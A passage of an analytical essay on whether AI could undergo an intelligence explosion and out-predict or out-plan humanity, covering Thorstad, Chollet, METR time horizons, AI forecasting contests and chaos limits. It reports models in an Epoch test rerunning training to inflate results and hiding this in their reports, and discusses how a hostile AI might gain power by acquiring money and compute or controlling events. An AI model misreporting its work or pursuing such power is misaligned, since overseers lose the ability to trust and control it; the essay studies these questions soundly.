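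### Thorstad's five reasons for doubt

In *Against the singularity hypothesis*, the philosopher David Thorstad (2022) accepts for the sake of argument that machines may approach human intelligence. He rejects the idea that their intelligence would then grow at an accelerating rate until they were orders of magnitude more intelligent than people.

Thorstad's opening objection is that such an extraordinary claim needs extraordinary evidence. In one of Bostrom's models, intelligence doubles in 7.5 months, grows a thousandfold within 17.9 months and becomes infinite at 18. Fast growth in the past is poor evidence for this, because such growth often levels off. In 1960, researchers extrapolated the world's accelerating population growth and projected an infinite population by 2026. Thorstad is right to ask for strong evidence, but some of the accounts he criticises involve machines as far beyond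 the cleverest human as that human is beyond a mouse. A system could be far smarter than the best humans, and dangerous, without being nearly that far ahead.

Thorstad also argues that good ideas become harder to find. In the 1950s, a billion dollars of drug research, adjusted for inflation, produced more than 40 approved drugs, but by the 2000s it produced less than one. Computer chips improved steadily between 1971 and 2014 only because companies put vastly more labour and money into research, while the productivity of that research fell eighteenfold. Thorstad thinks AIs doing research would face the same problem, since the easy discoveries run out whether humans or AIs are looking for them.

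Ideas can become harder to find while *r* stays above 1. In the table, each doubling needs more effort than the last even when growth accelerates, which happens if AI's capacity for research grows faster than the difficulty. By 80,000 Hours' figures, investment in semiconductors rose eighteenfold from 1971 to 2011, or about 4.2 doublings, while the computing power of a chip rose a millionfold, or about 20 doublings. Each doubling of investment therefore went with nearly five doublings of computing power. Returns on AI software may be much lower, and some of the gain in chips came from progress in other fields, but falling research productivity alone does not show that growth would slow.

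Bottlenecks are a more serious difficulty. If AI can speed up nine tenths of a process without limit but cannot speed up the last tenth at all, the whole process becomes at most ten times faster. The remaining tenth might be long training runs, experiments, or decisions that people insist on making themselves. Help Net Security's *OpenAI just hit a milestone on the road to self-improving AI* describes this risk at OpenAI, where tasks that are hard to automate could slow progress as they take up more of researchers' time. A tenfold speed-up would still be enormous, so a superintelligence could still be possible even if a bottleneck prevented an intelligence explosion.

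Thorstad's fourth reason is that shortages of energy and money, and the laws of physics, eventually limit growth. Those laws allow intelligence far above the human level, so this is more a limit on how long growth can continue than on whether AI can overtake people.

Lastly, Thorstad argues that intelligence grows much more slowly than computing power. In chess, Go, weather prediction and protein folding, exponential increases in computing power have brought only linear gains in performance. The number of transistors on a chip grew 33-million-fold in 50 years, but hardly anyone would call computers 33 million times more intelligent. However, whether growth is linear depends on the scale used to measure it. Chess ratings are logarithmic, so each gain of 400 points multiplies a player's odds of winning by about ten, and a steady rise in rating is an exponential rise in those odds. Thorstad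 invited his opponents to name a plausible measure of ability that grows exponentially, and wrote that nobody had done so. Since 2025 there has been at least one candidate, the length of the tasks that AI can complete.

### Chollet and Yudkowsky on self-improvement

In his 2017 essay *The impossibility of intelligence explosion*, François Chollet, who created the machine-learning library Keras, argued that intelligence depends on a body, an upbringing, tools and a culture, so improving a brain alone achieves little. If raw brainpower were decisive, he wrote, people with extremely high IQs would solve problems thought unsolvable and take over the world. In his view, it takes a civilisation to build a superhuman AI, and that AI could not build a greater one by itself, just as no single person could. He added that although civilisation has long been improving itself, science advances at a roughly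 steady pace because each discovery makes the next one harder.

In a reply that MIRI published the same year, Yudkowsky argues that the differences between people reveal little about what is possible, because all humans have brains of nearly the same size and design. Likewise, observing the cleverest chimpanzees would not have shown that humans could never reach the Moon. His main example is AlphaGo Zero, a program that taught itself the board game Go in three days, without studying any human games, and surpassed everything humans had learned about it. No one person could have reinvented that knowledge, so at least one machine has outdone a civilisation's accumulated work in one field.

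Yudkowsky also points out that a group's intelligence is not simply the sum of its members' intelligence. In 1999 the chess champion Garry Kasparov beat thousands of people who chose their moves together online, although they had thousands of times as much brain tissue. People share ideas slowly through speech and writing, but one large AI system might not have that problem.

Yudkowsky's examples count strongly against Chollet's claim of impossibility, but they are weaker evidence that self-improvement would be fast. Go has exact rules, so a computer can play millions of games and score each one immediately. AI research has no such immediate, exact test for its most important choices. Yudkowsky also broadly agrees that science has recently advanced at a steady pace, which he blames largely on human bureaucracy. If the cause is instead that discoveries are getting harder, AIs doing research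 would face the same difficulty.

Chollet wrote that human brains were never a significant bottleneck in designing AI. Yudkowsky answered with a rough guess that if AI researchers thought a thousand times faster but had the same computers, progress might be 50 times faster instead of a thousand. Treating that as a constant relationship in the growth model gives *a* = log 50 ÷ log 1,000 ≈ 0.57, so growth would accelerate only if *r* were above about 1.8. Progress could therefore speed up enormously at first without continuing to accelerate, unless returns to research are high or the supply of chips also grows.

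### Skills that need practice in the real world

AI could become excellent at AI research and remain poor at other things, a possibility the growth model leaves out by treating ability as a single quantity. Reed (2026) argues in *The Goodhart Singularity* that AI systems become good at what they can practise, and that AI companies lack the data to let them practise most skills. Programming is an exception because the internet holds a huge record of the work itself, while for most other work it holds only descriptions and advice. For example, learning to predict the text of a president's biography perfectly would not teach a model how to win an election.

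Reed argues that better algorithms, even if they could learn from much less data, would not help where the relevant data does not exist. Simulations would not help either, he argues, because AI researchers in a closed data centre could not tell whether a simulation matched reality. Some facts, such as which product people will prefer, do not exist until people can choose. Reed fears that an isolated system would keep improving at tests without gaining the skills the tests were meant to measure. For example, he notes that human maintainers of software projects would reject almost half of the solutions that automatic graders accept on one well-known programming test.

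Another answer is that AI could leave the data centre with few practical skills and learn the rest on the job, as people do. Reed doubts that AI researchers could design such a learner without a varied set of real problems to test it on. Present systems are not good at this kind of learning. Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) describes a test based on a complex board game. The results suggest that AI struggles to improve through repeated attempts.

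Reed's argument is a good reason to doubt that a sealed data centre would suddenly produce a system better than people at everything. It is a much weaker reason to think superintelligence is out of reach, which he does not claim. AI companies are connected to the wider economy. They can collect data from customers who already use AI for real work, or pay people to create data. Some dangerous skills also need little contact with the outside world. For instance, a model can practise breaking into computers on a private network, where success is easy to check.

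### Longer tasks and new proofs

Progress on tasks with checkable answers has been very fast. METR, a nonprofit that tests AI systems, measures this progress with a "time horizon". Testers record how long experts take on a large collection of tasks, mostly in software, and then give the same tasks to a model. The model's time horizon is the task length, in expert time, at which it succeeds 50% of the time. A ten-hour horizon therefore refers to work that takes experts ten hours, though the model may finish it in minutes.

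In March 2025 the best horizon was about an hour. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) found in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that by November 2026 public models had reached up to 27 hours on a new and harder set of tasks, and that horizons were doubling about every 3.6 months. If that rate continued, models would reach a working month of 167 hours around September 2027 and a working year of 2,000 hours about a year after that. On METR's coding and optimisation tasks, models already usually match or beat the skilled humans who tried them.

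The rate of doubling is more reliable than the number of hours. In *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, ErnestScribbler (2026) reanalysed the data to allow for uncertainty about how long the tasks take people. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version, whereas a systematic error in the human times could throw the horizons off by more than a factor of two in either direction. Equal ratios of task length also don't correspond to equal increases in difficulty. In *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, the statistician William Fithian (2026) found that tasks taking people anywhere from 2 to 30 minutes are nearly equally difficult for AI. Going from 3 minutes to 30 is therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases.

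The speed-up also appears in measures other than METR's. The research group Epoch AI fitted different growth curves to four measures of ability, and its *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) reports strong evidence of acceleration in three. The acceleration coincided with the arrival of reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering and have improved two to three times as fast as other models. But the three measures mostly cover programming and mathematics, where a computer can mark the answers and companies can train models on the results.

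The most striking evidence comes from mathematics. In 1946 Paul Erdős asked how many pairs among a set of points on a flat surface can be exactly one unit apart. A square grid of 100 points, spaced one unit apart, has 180 such pairs, and cleverer arrangements have more. Erdős conjectured that the number of pairs could grow only very slightly faster than the number of points. In May 2026 an OpenAI model disproved the conjecture, and nine outside mathematicians verified the proof, The Decoder reported that month in *OpenAI shifts the boundary of automated reasoning*.

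In November 2026, AI systems at Anthropic and then OpenAI settled a question from the late 1970s about two ways of combining the numbers in a square table. For a table with rows *a*, *b* and *c*, *d*, the determinant is *ad* − *bc* and the permanent is *ad* + *bc*. For a table with 20 rows, both are sums of more than two million trillion products. The minus signs in the determinant allow a shortcut that takes only a few thousand steps. The new theorem, VP ≠ VNP, implies that the permanent has no comparable shortcut using addition and multiplication, because the number of steps must grow faster than any fixed power of the table's size. Scott Aaronson described the proofs that month in a post, *I've been drinking wine in my kitchen*, and a computer has checked versions of both line by line.

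OpenAI's models proved a 1991 conjecture about how sharply waves can focus, and OpenAI published the proof in *Working with academic communities to build scientific understanding* (October 2026). The 1991 conjecture implies the Kakeya conjecture, which concerns how little room is needed to turn a needle, in spaces of every dimension. Human mathematicians had settled the three-dimensional case of the Kakeya conjecture only in 2025.

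Nobody had solved these problems before, so the models could not have copied the answers from their training data. The solutions are strong evidence that AI can produce original ideas when it can test them quickly, but much weaker evidence that it can do so in work where nobody can tell for months whether an idea was good.

### Where AI research still falls short

AI research includes a lot of work of that kind. *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026) describes an October test in which Epoch AI asked two models to invent a new method for training AI. Researchers had recently published such a method, in which a model learns from its own earlier mistakes, but neither model had seen it. Each model received 3,000 hours of computing time on AI chips and had to do everything itself, from coming up with the idea to analysing the results. Epoch AI then compared each model's best method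 with the one the researchers had published.

After adjusting for the extra time its method took, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol achieved 15% of the human method's gain, apparently by adapting techniques it already knew. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 achieved 2%, which was no real improvement. Both models repeated nearly identical training runs so that a lucky result would make their method look better, and they hid or played this down in their reports. Two newer models, which had probably seen the human method in training, did better but still did not match it. This suggests that the models had trouble both thinking of a good idea and carrying it out.

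The test used a single method, which was worth publishing because it had worked. Many human researchers with the same budget would also have failed to invent something as good. Even so, an intelligence explosion would require AI to produce such advances repeatedly and report honestly on whether they work.

Models are also weak at choosing which ideas to pursue. In *TASTE* (August 2026), Baig, Joren and Benton gave models 92 pairs of AI safety research proposals and asked which proposal in each pair was better. The best model agreed with the experts' choice 60% of the time, compared with an estimated 77% for people. Sarah Wang reran the test in November in *GPT-6.2 Astra scores below chance on TASTE*, and two newer models scored near chance and one below it. With 92 pairs, luck alone often moves a score by five percentage points, so the test cannot show that models have got worse. But the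 scores show no sign of the rapid improvement seen in programming and mathematics.

METR found a similar weakness in its November tests, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). Models designed new ways to evaluate AI, but METR's staff considered none of them useful. The models were also worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. Kinniment and colleagues nevertheless found that models were improving on tasks that are hard to score, so the weakness may not last.

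AI can speed up research a great deal without taking over the decisions. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) is the most direct outside study of this speed-up, and Newsroom America summarises its finding as a possible doubling in the pace of AI progress at the company. Outsiders cannot properly check that figure because Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR found most informative. METR also says much of that evidence had several plausible interpretations. Help Net Security reports that AI agents at OpenAI now log 3.1 working days for every eight hours of human work, whereas in June 2026 they still did less work than people. The OpenAI figures measure how much work the agents do, not how much faster research advances.

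### Predictions so far and forecasts of AGI

Several sceptical expectations have failed. In 2017 Chollet described AI as extremely specialised, able to play Go or sort pictures into known categories, and took this as a sign that all intelligence is specialised. A single model can now write software, prove theorems and answer questions on almost any subject. Thorstad's remark that no measure of ability grows exponentially is also out of date, because time horizons do, although people can dispute whether they measure intelligence. When a researcher at Epoch AI first tried to hand over his own work to AI, it failed every task. *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) tested models on a larger set of the organisation's tasks, including graphic design and planning research, and the best models scored 65% on average.

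Even people who expected fast progress have been surprised. In January 2026, Ajeya Cotra predicted a time horizon of about 24 hours by the end of the year. Cotra (2026) explains in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* that by March a new model had already reached about 12 hours and that her forecast looked much too low. In November, METR measured 27 hours, which is close to her prediction, but it used a harder set of tasks.

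Other doubts remain. AI has not independently invented training methods as good as the best human ones, and it is still unreliable at judging research and learning from experience. No one has refuted Reed's claim that many skills require real-world practice. On the other side of the debate, early writers took seriously the idea that AI might improve itself to superintelligence overnight, but few people now find this plausible, according to 80,000 Hours, because experiments and training take time.

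Leading developers expect AGI soon. Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, expects it within two to three years, The Free Press Journal reported in *'It's Soon'* (October 2026). He means a system with the full range of human cognitive abilities, and has proposed testing whether an AI trained only on what people knew in 1911 could work out general relativity. His co-founder Shane Legg gives a 65% chance of "Minimal AGI" before 2028, according to Digg's *Shane Legg gives 'Minimal AGI' before 2028 a 65% shot* (November 2026). Legg means a system that can do the cognitive tasks people can typically do, which is a lower bar than Hassabis's. Both men know the technology well, but their company benefits from high expectations. Neither forecast is about superintelligence. 80,000 Hours reports that experts gave a 10% chance of AI becoming vastly more capable than humans within two years of AGI,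 a figure it considers low.

Some well-informed critics expect much slower change. Narayanan and Kapoor argued in *AI as Normal Technology* (2025) that AI will transform the economy over decades, because organisations are slow to adopt new technology. Naam, who had earlier argued that hard problems would prevent an explosion, now relies on data from inside AI companies. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compares the length of task that AI completes 80% of the time in real work with the length forecasters would infer from METR's trend. For September 2026, the trend implied almost 27 hours, which was 133 times OpenAI's internal figure of about 12 minutes and 177 times Google's figure of about 9 minutes.

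Naam's comparison has weaknesses. He had to convert scores on a general index of AI ability into time horizons, he had no comparable data from Anthropic, and critics object that some real tasks may be impossible. Succeeding 80% of the time is also harder than succeeding half the time, though the comparison uses the same standard on both sides. Even so, a gap of more than a hundredfold is too large to ignore, and Naam finds that it is growing. In the other tests too, AI does far better on well-defined problems than on the untidy work around them.

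## How much extra intelligence improves prediction and planning

Much of the messy work that AI still does badly consists of predicting what will happen and deciding how to respond. A superintelligence that tried to take control would have to do both, despite accidents and competing plans. If extra intelligence improves prediction only slightly, such a system could be far better than people at mathematics but little better at predicting events.

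### Power, tools and irreducible error

Narayanan and Kapoor make the fullest case for this view in *AI as Normal Technology*, their 2025 essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute. They think the debate should focus on power, meaning the ability to modify one's environment, rather than on intelligence, which doesn't guarantee power. People today have nearly the same brains as their distant ancestors, but they can alter the planet's climate because they have better knowledge and tools. Narayanan discussed these ideas in October 2026 on The Ezra Klein Show, in an episode titled *Intelligence Isn't Power*.

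Because AI is a tool, Narayanan and Kapoor compare it with people who use it rather than with unaided people. They see no useful sense in which AI is more intelligent than people using AI. They accept that AI's capabilities may grow indefinitely, and propose keeping people in control by limiting the power that capable systems acquire, through audits, monitoring, restricted access and automatic shut-offs.

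The history supports a weaker conclusion than Narayanan and Kapoor's. Humans had modern brains for well over 100,000 years before they built cities, so intelligence alone does not bring power quickly. But no animal less intelligent than humans has invented comparable tools, and an AI might turn intelligence into power faster than people did. The comparison with AI-assisted people also assumes that they have a trustworthy assistant about as capable as the hostile system. If the most capable AI is the hostile one, its opponents must rely on weaker tools or on copies of the system they are fighting. In chess, as Narayanan and Kapoor acknowledge, a human partner can hardly do better than defer to the machine.

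In "AI as Normal Technology," Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor expect few real-world tasks to resemble chess, which rewards long and fast calculation. They argue that people are already close to the irreducible error in some important tasks. This is the part of a prediction's error that no amount of intelligence can remove with the information available.

A common measure of forecasting error, the Brier score, makes this easier to see. It is the square of the difference between the forecast probability and the outcome, which counts as 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. Lower is better, and always answering 50% scores 0.25. Suppose that, given everything anyone can find out, an event has a 70% chance of happening. A forecaster who gives it probability *q* will score on average

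0.7 × 0.3 + (*q* − 0.7)² = 0.21 + (*q* − 0.7)².

If the available evidence gives an event a 70% chance of happening, a forecaster who says 60% has an expected Brier score (average squared error) of 0.22. A perfect reasoner would say 70% and have an expected score of 0.21, so perfect reasoning reduces the error in this case by less than 5%.

New information can lower that floor. Suppose a private poll would reveal whether the event's chance is really 90% or 50%, with equal odds of each. The best possible average score is then the average of 0.09 and 0.25, which is 0.17. The poll improves the score by 0.04, four times as much as perfect reasoning did. An AI might therefore gain more from finding data that others overlook than from reasoning better about data they already have.

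Narayanan and Kapoor make two predictions from their argument. The first is that AI "will not be able to meaningfully outperform trained humans" at forecasting geopolitical events such as elections, particularly if the humans work in teams and especially if they have simple automated tools. The second is that the same will hold for "persuading people to act against their own self-interest", a claim that requires separate tests on people. They admit that "meaningfully" leaves some room for argument, because it is unclear how much to allow for minor human weaknesses such as poorly calibrated probabilities or limited patience.

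Scott Alexander, of the blog Astral Codex Ten, objected that there is no reason to expect natural selection to have given people the best possible forecasting ability. In *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* (2025), Narayanan and Kapoor reply that they meant trained people with modern tools, not the evolved brain alone. They add that the irreducible error can change, since better polling lowers it and AI can improve human forecasters too. This position is more reasonable but harder to test, because a gain for AI can also count as a gain for the people who use it.

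Narayanan (2026), in *What will be left for us to work on?*, a keynote to machine-learning researchers, defends the framework as correct unless there is some discontinuity, such as AI that repeatedly improves itself. He takes that possibility seriously, but he envisions people and AI forming a "co-superintelligence". Another 2026 essay by the pair, for the Knight First Amendment Institute, deals with misuse, not forecasting or persuasion. They would rather strengthen society's defences than restrict what AI companies release. They also concede that an attacker, unlike a business, can use a new ability without slow organisational change first. The same would be true of a hostile AI, so slow adoption by businesses offers little protection against one.

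### Chaos and the weather

One source of irreducible error has a precise mathematical form. In a chaotic system, small differences in the starting state grow exponentially. If *e*₀ is the error in measuring the system now, the error after time *t* is roughly

*e*(*t*) = *e*₀ × exp(*kt*),

where *k* is the rate at which errors grow. A forecast becomes useless once its error reaches some limit *E*. Setting *e*(*t*) equal to *E* and solving for the time gives

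*T* = (1/*k*) × ln(*E*/*e*₀).

Because the measurement error is inside a logarithm, making it *m* times smaller extends the forecast by only (1/*k*) × ln *m*.

Suppose errors double every two days, which makes *k* about 0.35 per day. A forecaster knows today's temperature to within 0.1 degrees and considers a forecast useless once its error reaches 3.2 degrees. The error reaches that limit after five doublings, so the forecast is useful for ten days. With instruments a thousand times more accurate, the starting error is 0.0001 degrees. A thousandfold increase is almost exactly ten doublings, so the forecast lasts about 20 days longer, or 30 days in all. A second thousandfold improvement adds only another 20 days. A forecast for a year ahead would need a starting error about 10⁵⁵ times smaller than the 3.2-degree limit, which no instrument could achieve.

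Real weather is harder still, because small disturbances grow faster than large ones. An error about a single gust soon becomes an error about a thundercloud, and later about a whole weather system. The meteorologist Edward Lorenz showed in 1969 that this can put a finite limit on forecasts, however good the measurements are. In a standard theory of turbulence, each time the size of a disturbance halves, its error takes only about 63% as long to spread to disturbances twice as large. If the spread from 500 to 1,000 kilometres takes five days, the step before it takes 3.2 days, the one before that takes two, and so on. Adding up all the steps, down to the smallest disturbance imaginable, gives

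5 ÷ (1 − 0.63) ≈ 13.5 days.

Measuring finer and finer detail therefore extends forecasts by less and less. In *What Is the Predictability Limit of Midlatitude Weather?* (2019), Zhang and colleagues used detailed simulations and found a similar limit of about two weeks. They also found that making the errors in a forecast's starting conditions ten times smaller than today's would extend useful forecasts by at most five days.

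Jeffrey Heninger applies this reasoning to AI in *Superintelligence Is Not Omniscience* (2023), an essay for the research group AI Impacts. He argues that chaos puts a ceiling on some predictions, whatever the intelligence of the predictor. His example in a companion piece is pinball. Each bounce off a round bumper multiplies the uncertainty in the ball's position by about five. An uncertainty the width of an atom, 10⁻¹⁰ metres, grows over 12 bounces to

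5¹² × 10⁻¹⁰ ≈ 0.024 metres,

about the size of the bumper itself. After that, not even a superintelligence could tell where the ball would go.

Some features of a chaotic system are still predictable. Nobody can forecast the temperature in Paris on a particular day next July, but July will almost certainly be warmer than January. Much of human life is also predictable, since most people turn up for work and most laws stay in force from one year to the next. Nobody has reliably measured *k* for an election campaign or a trade war, so we cannot use the weather calculation to work out how far ahead a superintelligence could predict politics.

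The formula also assumes that the forecaster has an accurate model of the system. Where that model is poor, a better one can improve forecasts without better measurements, as happened with hurricane forecasting in 2026. AFP reported in *AI sharpens hurricane forecasts, but humans still call the shots* (November 2026) that a Google DeepMind model's three-day forecasts are now, on average, as good as earlier models' two-day ones. Michael Lowry compared the DeepMind model with the US National Hurricane Center's official forecasts for the season up to 6 September in *The AI Model that Continues to Blow Away the Competition* (September 2026). The model predicted the paths of storms more accurately, by up to 30% at five days, and predicted their strength about as well.

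The centre's expert staff have used AI models since June 2025, so an AI model alone did better than experts with AI help, at least on storm paths over part of a season. This is evidence against assuming that AI-assisted people always do at least as well as AI alone. The gain was only about one extra day of foresight, which fits what chaos theory would suggest.

### AI against expert forecasters

The geopolitical part of Narayanan and Kapoor's first prediction can now be tested directly. Metaculus, a forecasting website, compares a team of professional forecasters with a team of the best AI bots on the same questions. *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026) gives the scores below. A negative score means the bots did worse, and zero would mean a tie.

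| Season | Bot team's score against the professionals |
|---|---|
| Third quarter of 2024 | −11.3 |
| Fourth quarter of 2024 | −8.9 |
| First quarter of 2025 | −17.7 |
| Second quarter of 2025 | −20.0 |
| Spring 2026 | −1.25 |
| Summer 2026 | −0.26 |

The summer gap is so small that two equally good teams would differ by at least that much about 94% of the time. Four of the ten professionals beat every bot, but professionals took only six of the top ten places, down from nine the season before.

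A separate contest, the Metaculus Cup, has had similar results. Each season has about fifty questions, such as who will win an election in Nepal. In spring 2026, people took the first two places and a bot came third, according to Alexander's *The AI Superforecasters Are Here* (2026). On 20 August, during the summer cup, bots held first, fourth and fifth place, according to De Neufville's *Tetlock Among the Machines* (2026). A year earlier, De Neufville had written that AI could not compete with the best people on social and political questions, but he now thinks it is close. He works with the company that built the bot that came third in the spring.

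ForecastBench compares AI with superforecasters, people with an outstanding forecasting record. *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench*, a July 2026 post by the Forecasting Research Institute, which runs the benchmark, reports that the best system, from Cassi AI, was statistically level with the superforecasters, as were systems from xAI and Google DeepMind. In preliminary results, 17 AI entries ranked above the superforecasters on computer-generated questions about data such as share prices and economic statistics. Those questions favour forecasters who can look up a lot of data. Cassi's system was also the first to rank above the superforecasters' median forecast on questions from prediction markets and forecasting sites, which more often require judgement about one-off events.

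The institute last collected superforecasters' predictions for that comparison in 2024, so it has to estimate statistically how superforecasters would have done on later questions. *Not So Fast*, by Good Judgment, a company that sells superforecasters' predictions, also objects that many of the market questions, such as whether Messi would score more World Cup goals than Ronaldo, need little judgement.

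Entrants also receive the market's current price, so a system could do well by copying it. Dominus (2026) checked whether any forecaster on ForecastBench had improved on that price as of 11 August. Of the 527 forecasters, 442 did worse than the price. With so many entrants, about 26 would pass a 5% significance test by luck, and none passed once Dominus corrected for this. Cassi's system and the superforecasters' median came closest.

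Forecasters can, however, be more accurate than market prices. Good Judgment's *Superforecasters Outscored Polymarket on the 2026 Senate Races* (2026) reports that human superforecasters had an average Brier score of 0.086 on 16 races, against 0.101 for the betting market Polymarket (lower is better). These scores assume that the Democrat wins the undecided race in Alaska, but the superforecasters stay ahead if she loses. Sixteen races is a small sample, and about two fifths of the gap comes from Iowa, where the superforecasters gave the winner a 52% chance and the market gave him 43%.

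Narayanan and Kapoor's first prediction has held so far, because the best AI matches expert forecasters on geopolitical questions without clearly surpassing them. But the bots closed a 20-point gap in about a year, and they caught up too recently for us to know whether they have reached a limit. The prediction will be wrong if they keep improving, but if they stay at about the human level for several years, that will support the idea that the irreducible error is close to that level.

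### How much room is left above the experts

Forecasters disagree about how much AI forecasting will improve. Daniel Reeves co-wrote a 2010 study in which prediction markets beat simple statistical models by only about 3% on American football games and 6% on box-office takings. If most of the remaining error is irreducible, even a superintelligence could do little better. Reeves argues in *Contra Scott Alexander on AI Superforecasting* that Alexander is too ready to extrapolate the recent progress of AI forecasters.

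Alexander replies in *Does Forecasting Have Room At The Top?* that sport is a misleading example because leagues deliberately keep games uncertain. They use salary caps and draft rules to make teams more equal, because few people would watch if the result were obvious. On Metaculus, professional forecasters beat uninformed guessing by 0.13 Brier points, about three times the markets' margin in the sports data.

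Alexander then makes three rough estimates of the best that AI could do. Each is for an event that will happen but that a market of expert forecasters puts at 50%. If AI improved on the best people by as much as prediction markets improved on simple models, its forecast would average 54%. If it improved by as much as an elite team called Samotsvety improved on ordinary superforecasters, the figure would be 56%. The third estimate, 62%, is based on chess, where computers can now beat top players after giving up more than two pawns. Alexander calls much of this napkin maths, but he puts a 70% chance on AI going far beyond the best human forecasters.

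An average of 54% sounds trivial, but it can hide a substantial advantage. Suppose an AI gives a 64% chance to half of the events that the market considers toss-ups and 36% to the other half, and suppose that its probabilities are accurate. Its average forecast for the events that happen is then

0.64 × 0.64 + 0.36 × 0.36 ≈ 0.54,

yet it picks the right side 64% of the time. Someone who could place hundreds of separate bets with that advantage would almost certainly come out ahead. The founder of one forecasting company told Alexander that his AI had turned $35 into $2 million in seven months on the betting site Kalshi. He did not expect to repeat the feat, because the AI had already taken the easy money.

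The same advantage helps less when a plan needs several judgements in a row to be right. If a plan depends on five independent toss-ups, an ordinary forecaster gets all five right 3% of the time, and this AI does so about 11% of the time. The AI is more than three times as likely to succeed, but its plan still fails about nine times in ten.

Planning also requires forecasting what would happen if the planner took a certain action, not just what is likely to happen. *The AI Forecasting Agenda* (Alexander, 2026) reports that about a year earlier, the Forecasting Research Institute had found that AI did significantly worse on questions of the form "if this happens, how likely is that?" Experts at the institute expected gradual improvement but thought AI was still behind the best superforecasters on such questions.

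Even a correct answer to a question of that form may not help a planner. For example, an opposition victory can predict a bad economy without causing it, because an economic slump can make the victory more likely and also continue after the election. To study whether AI can tell causation from correlation, the institute is using *Freeciv*, a computer strategy game in which researchers can reload a saved game, change one decision and see what difference it makes.

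AI progress has been unusually hard to predict. According to Alexander, leading human and AI forecasters have underestimated it every year. He says that in the summer of 2026 they gave AI only a 5% chance of solving a Millennium Problem (one of seven famous mathematical questions) that year. Skill at forecasting ordinary political questions may therefore not carry over to every new situation.

### Long-range plans and large organisations

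In *AI will change the world, but won't take it over by playing "3-dimensional chess"* (2022), the computer scientists Boaz Barak and Ben Edelman argue that extra ability to process information helps less the further ahead a plan reaches, because the plan's success depends more on events that nobody could have foreseen. AI could therefore be vastly better than people at work with quick results, such as programming, but only slightly better at leading a company or a country over many years.

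Barak and Edelman also note that successful leaders are usually intelligent but seldom have the exceptional reasoning ability of top scientists. If long-range strategy rewarded intelligence as strongly as mathematics does, the most intelligent people would presumably be in charge. They also think people could get most of the benefits of AI by using systems designed for short tasks as tools, which would leave a scheming system with little advantage.

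The evidence from leaders is weak, as is Chollet's evidence from people with high IQs, because all humans have similar brains. Leaders also need charm, reputation and luck, and superintelligence by definition includes social skill. The mathematical part of the argument is stronger. If errors double every two days, a planner who starts with half as much error as her rival can predict two days further ahead, whether the rival can predict two days ahead or two hundred. Those two extra days are a much smaller fraction of a long plan than of a short one.

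Size makes planning harder, as time does. The political scientist Henry Farrell and the statistician Cosma Shalizi argued in 2026 that no optimiser, however powerful, can remove the trade-offs of large organisations. A head office can't act on every detail its staff know, so it relies on summaries such as budgets, categories and targets. Coarse summaries leave out facts that matter locally, while detailed ones take longer to collect and go out of date sooner. Giving local managers more freedom solves part of the problem but makes their decisions harder to coordinate.

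Shalizi had earlier examined an extreme case, the central planning of a whole economy, in *In Soviet Union, Optimization Problem Optimizes You* (2012). With standard methods, the work of finding an optimal plan grows roughly as the number of products to the power 3.5. A thousand times as many products means about 30 billion times as much work, so a calculation that took a second would take about a thousand years. The number of products rises quickly in a realistic plan, because bread in one city today and bread in another city next week must count as separate products.

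A superintelligence could avoid much of that calculation by accepting an approximate plan, just as delivery companies accept a route slightly longer than the shortest one. It might also coordinate better than a human organisation. Copies of one AI could exchange far more information than people can in meetings, and if they shared goals they wouldn't need managers to keep them from pursuing their own interests. But messages would still take time to arrive, local conditions would still change, and the planner would still have to decide which goals to sacrifice when they conflicted. More computing power would not settle that decision, because it depends on what the planner values.

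The governments and companies that would oppose a hostile AI also face these trade-offs. To win, the AI would need an organisation that handled them better than its opponents did, but it wouldn't need to avoid them entirely.

### Planning without long-range prediction

A planner can also succeed without predicting far ahead. The equation for chaotic errors assumes a single measurement. If errors double every two days, someone who fixes a plan 20 days in advance has to handle an error about a thousand times the original. Measuring again and correcting course every two days keeps the error to at most twice the original. Similarly, pinball players can't predict a dozen bounces, but they can keep the ball in play for a long time by watching it and timing the flippers.

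AI could have a large advantage where fast reactions matter, because computers can watch many events at once and respond before a committee could meet. The advantage is greatest where the response is also digital. A system could detect a shortage of machine parts in a second, but a factory would still take weeks to make them.

Keeping options open reduces the need for foresight in another way. Suppose there are two ways to reach a goal, and each has an independent 50% chance of proving workable. Someone who must choose one today succeeds half the time, while someone who can prepare both and wait to see which works succeeds 75% of the time, without being any better at prediction. Preparing both takes more resources, and if the plan is secret, each extra preparation is another thing people might notice. An AI with a long-term aim could still begin with steps that would be useful in almost any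 future, such as acquiring money and computing power.

The most effective way to make the world predictable is to control it. A farmer with a greenhouse relies less on weather forecasts, and a government that rigs an election can predict who will win. Chaos can even help someone who can intervene, because small pushes have large effects. NASA used this sensitivity in the 1980s to send a satellite past a comet. The carefully timed manoeuvres and repeated swings past the Moon took far less fuel than a direct change of course would have.

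Barak and Edelman's argument is therefore strongest against a secret plan that an AI works out in advance and carries out over many years. It is weaker against an AI that improvises, and weaker still against one that already controls much of what it is trying to predict. But an AI needs power to control events, and one that starts with very little must get through its riskiest period while people can still surprise it and before it can recover from a serious mistake.

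## Whether a smarter side with fewer resources wins

An AI that started with little power would face opponents who control armies, money, factories and the AI's electricity supply. Whether greater intelligence could make up for this depends on how skill trades off against resources. Robert Miles, who makes videos about AI safety, has compared humanity to an amateur playing a chess grandmaster. The amateur can't say which move will lose the game, but will almost certainly lose. In chess, the stronger player can also start with pieces missing, which lets us measure how much material offsets a given difference in skill.

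### Chess engines that start with pieces missing

Chess players measure skill with Elo ratings. A player rated *D* points above an opponent has an expected score of

*E* = 1/(1 + 10^(−*D*/400)),

where a win counts as 1 and a draw as ½. A player with a 400-point advantage should score 1/(1 + 0.1) ≈ 0.91 points a game.

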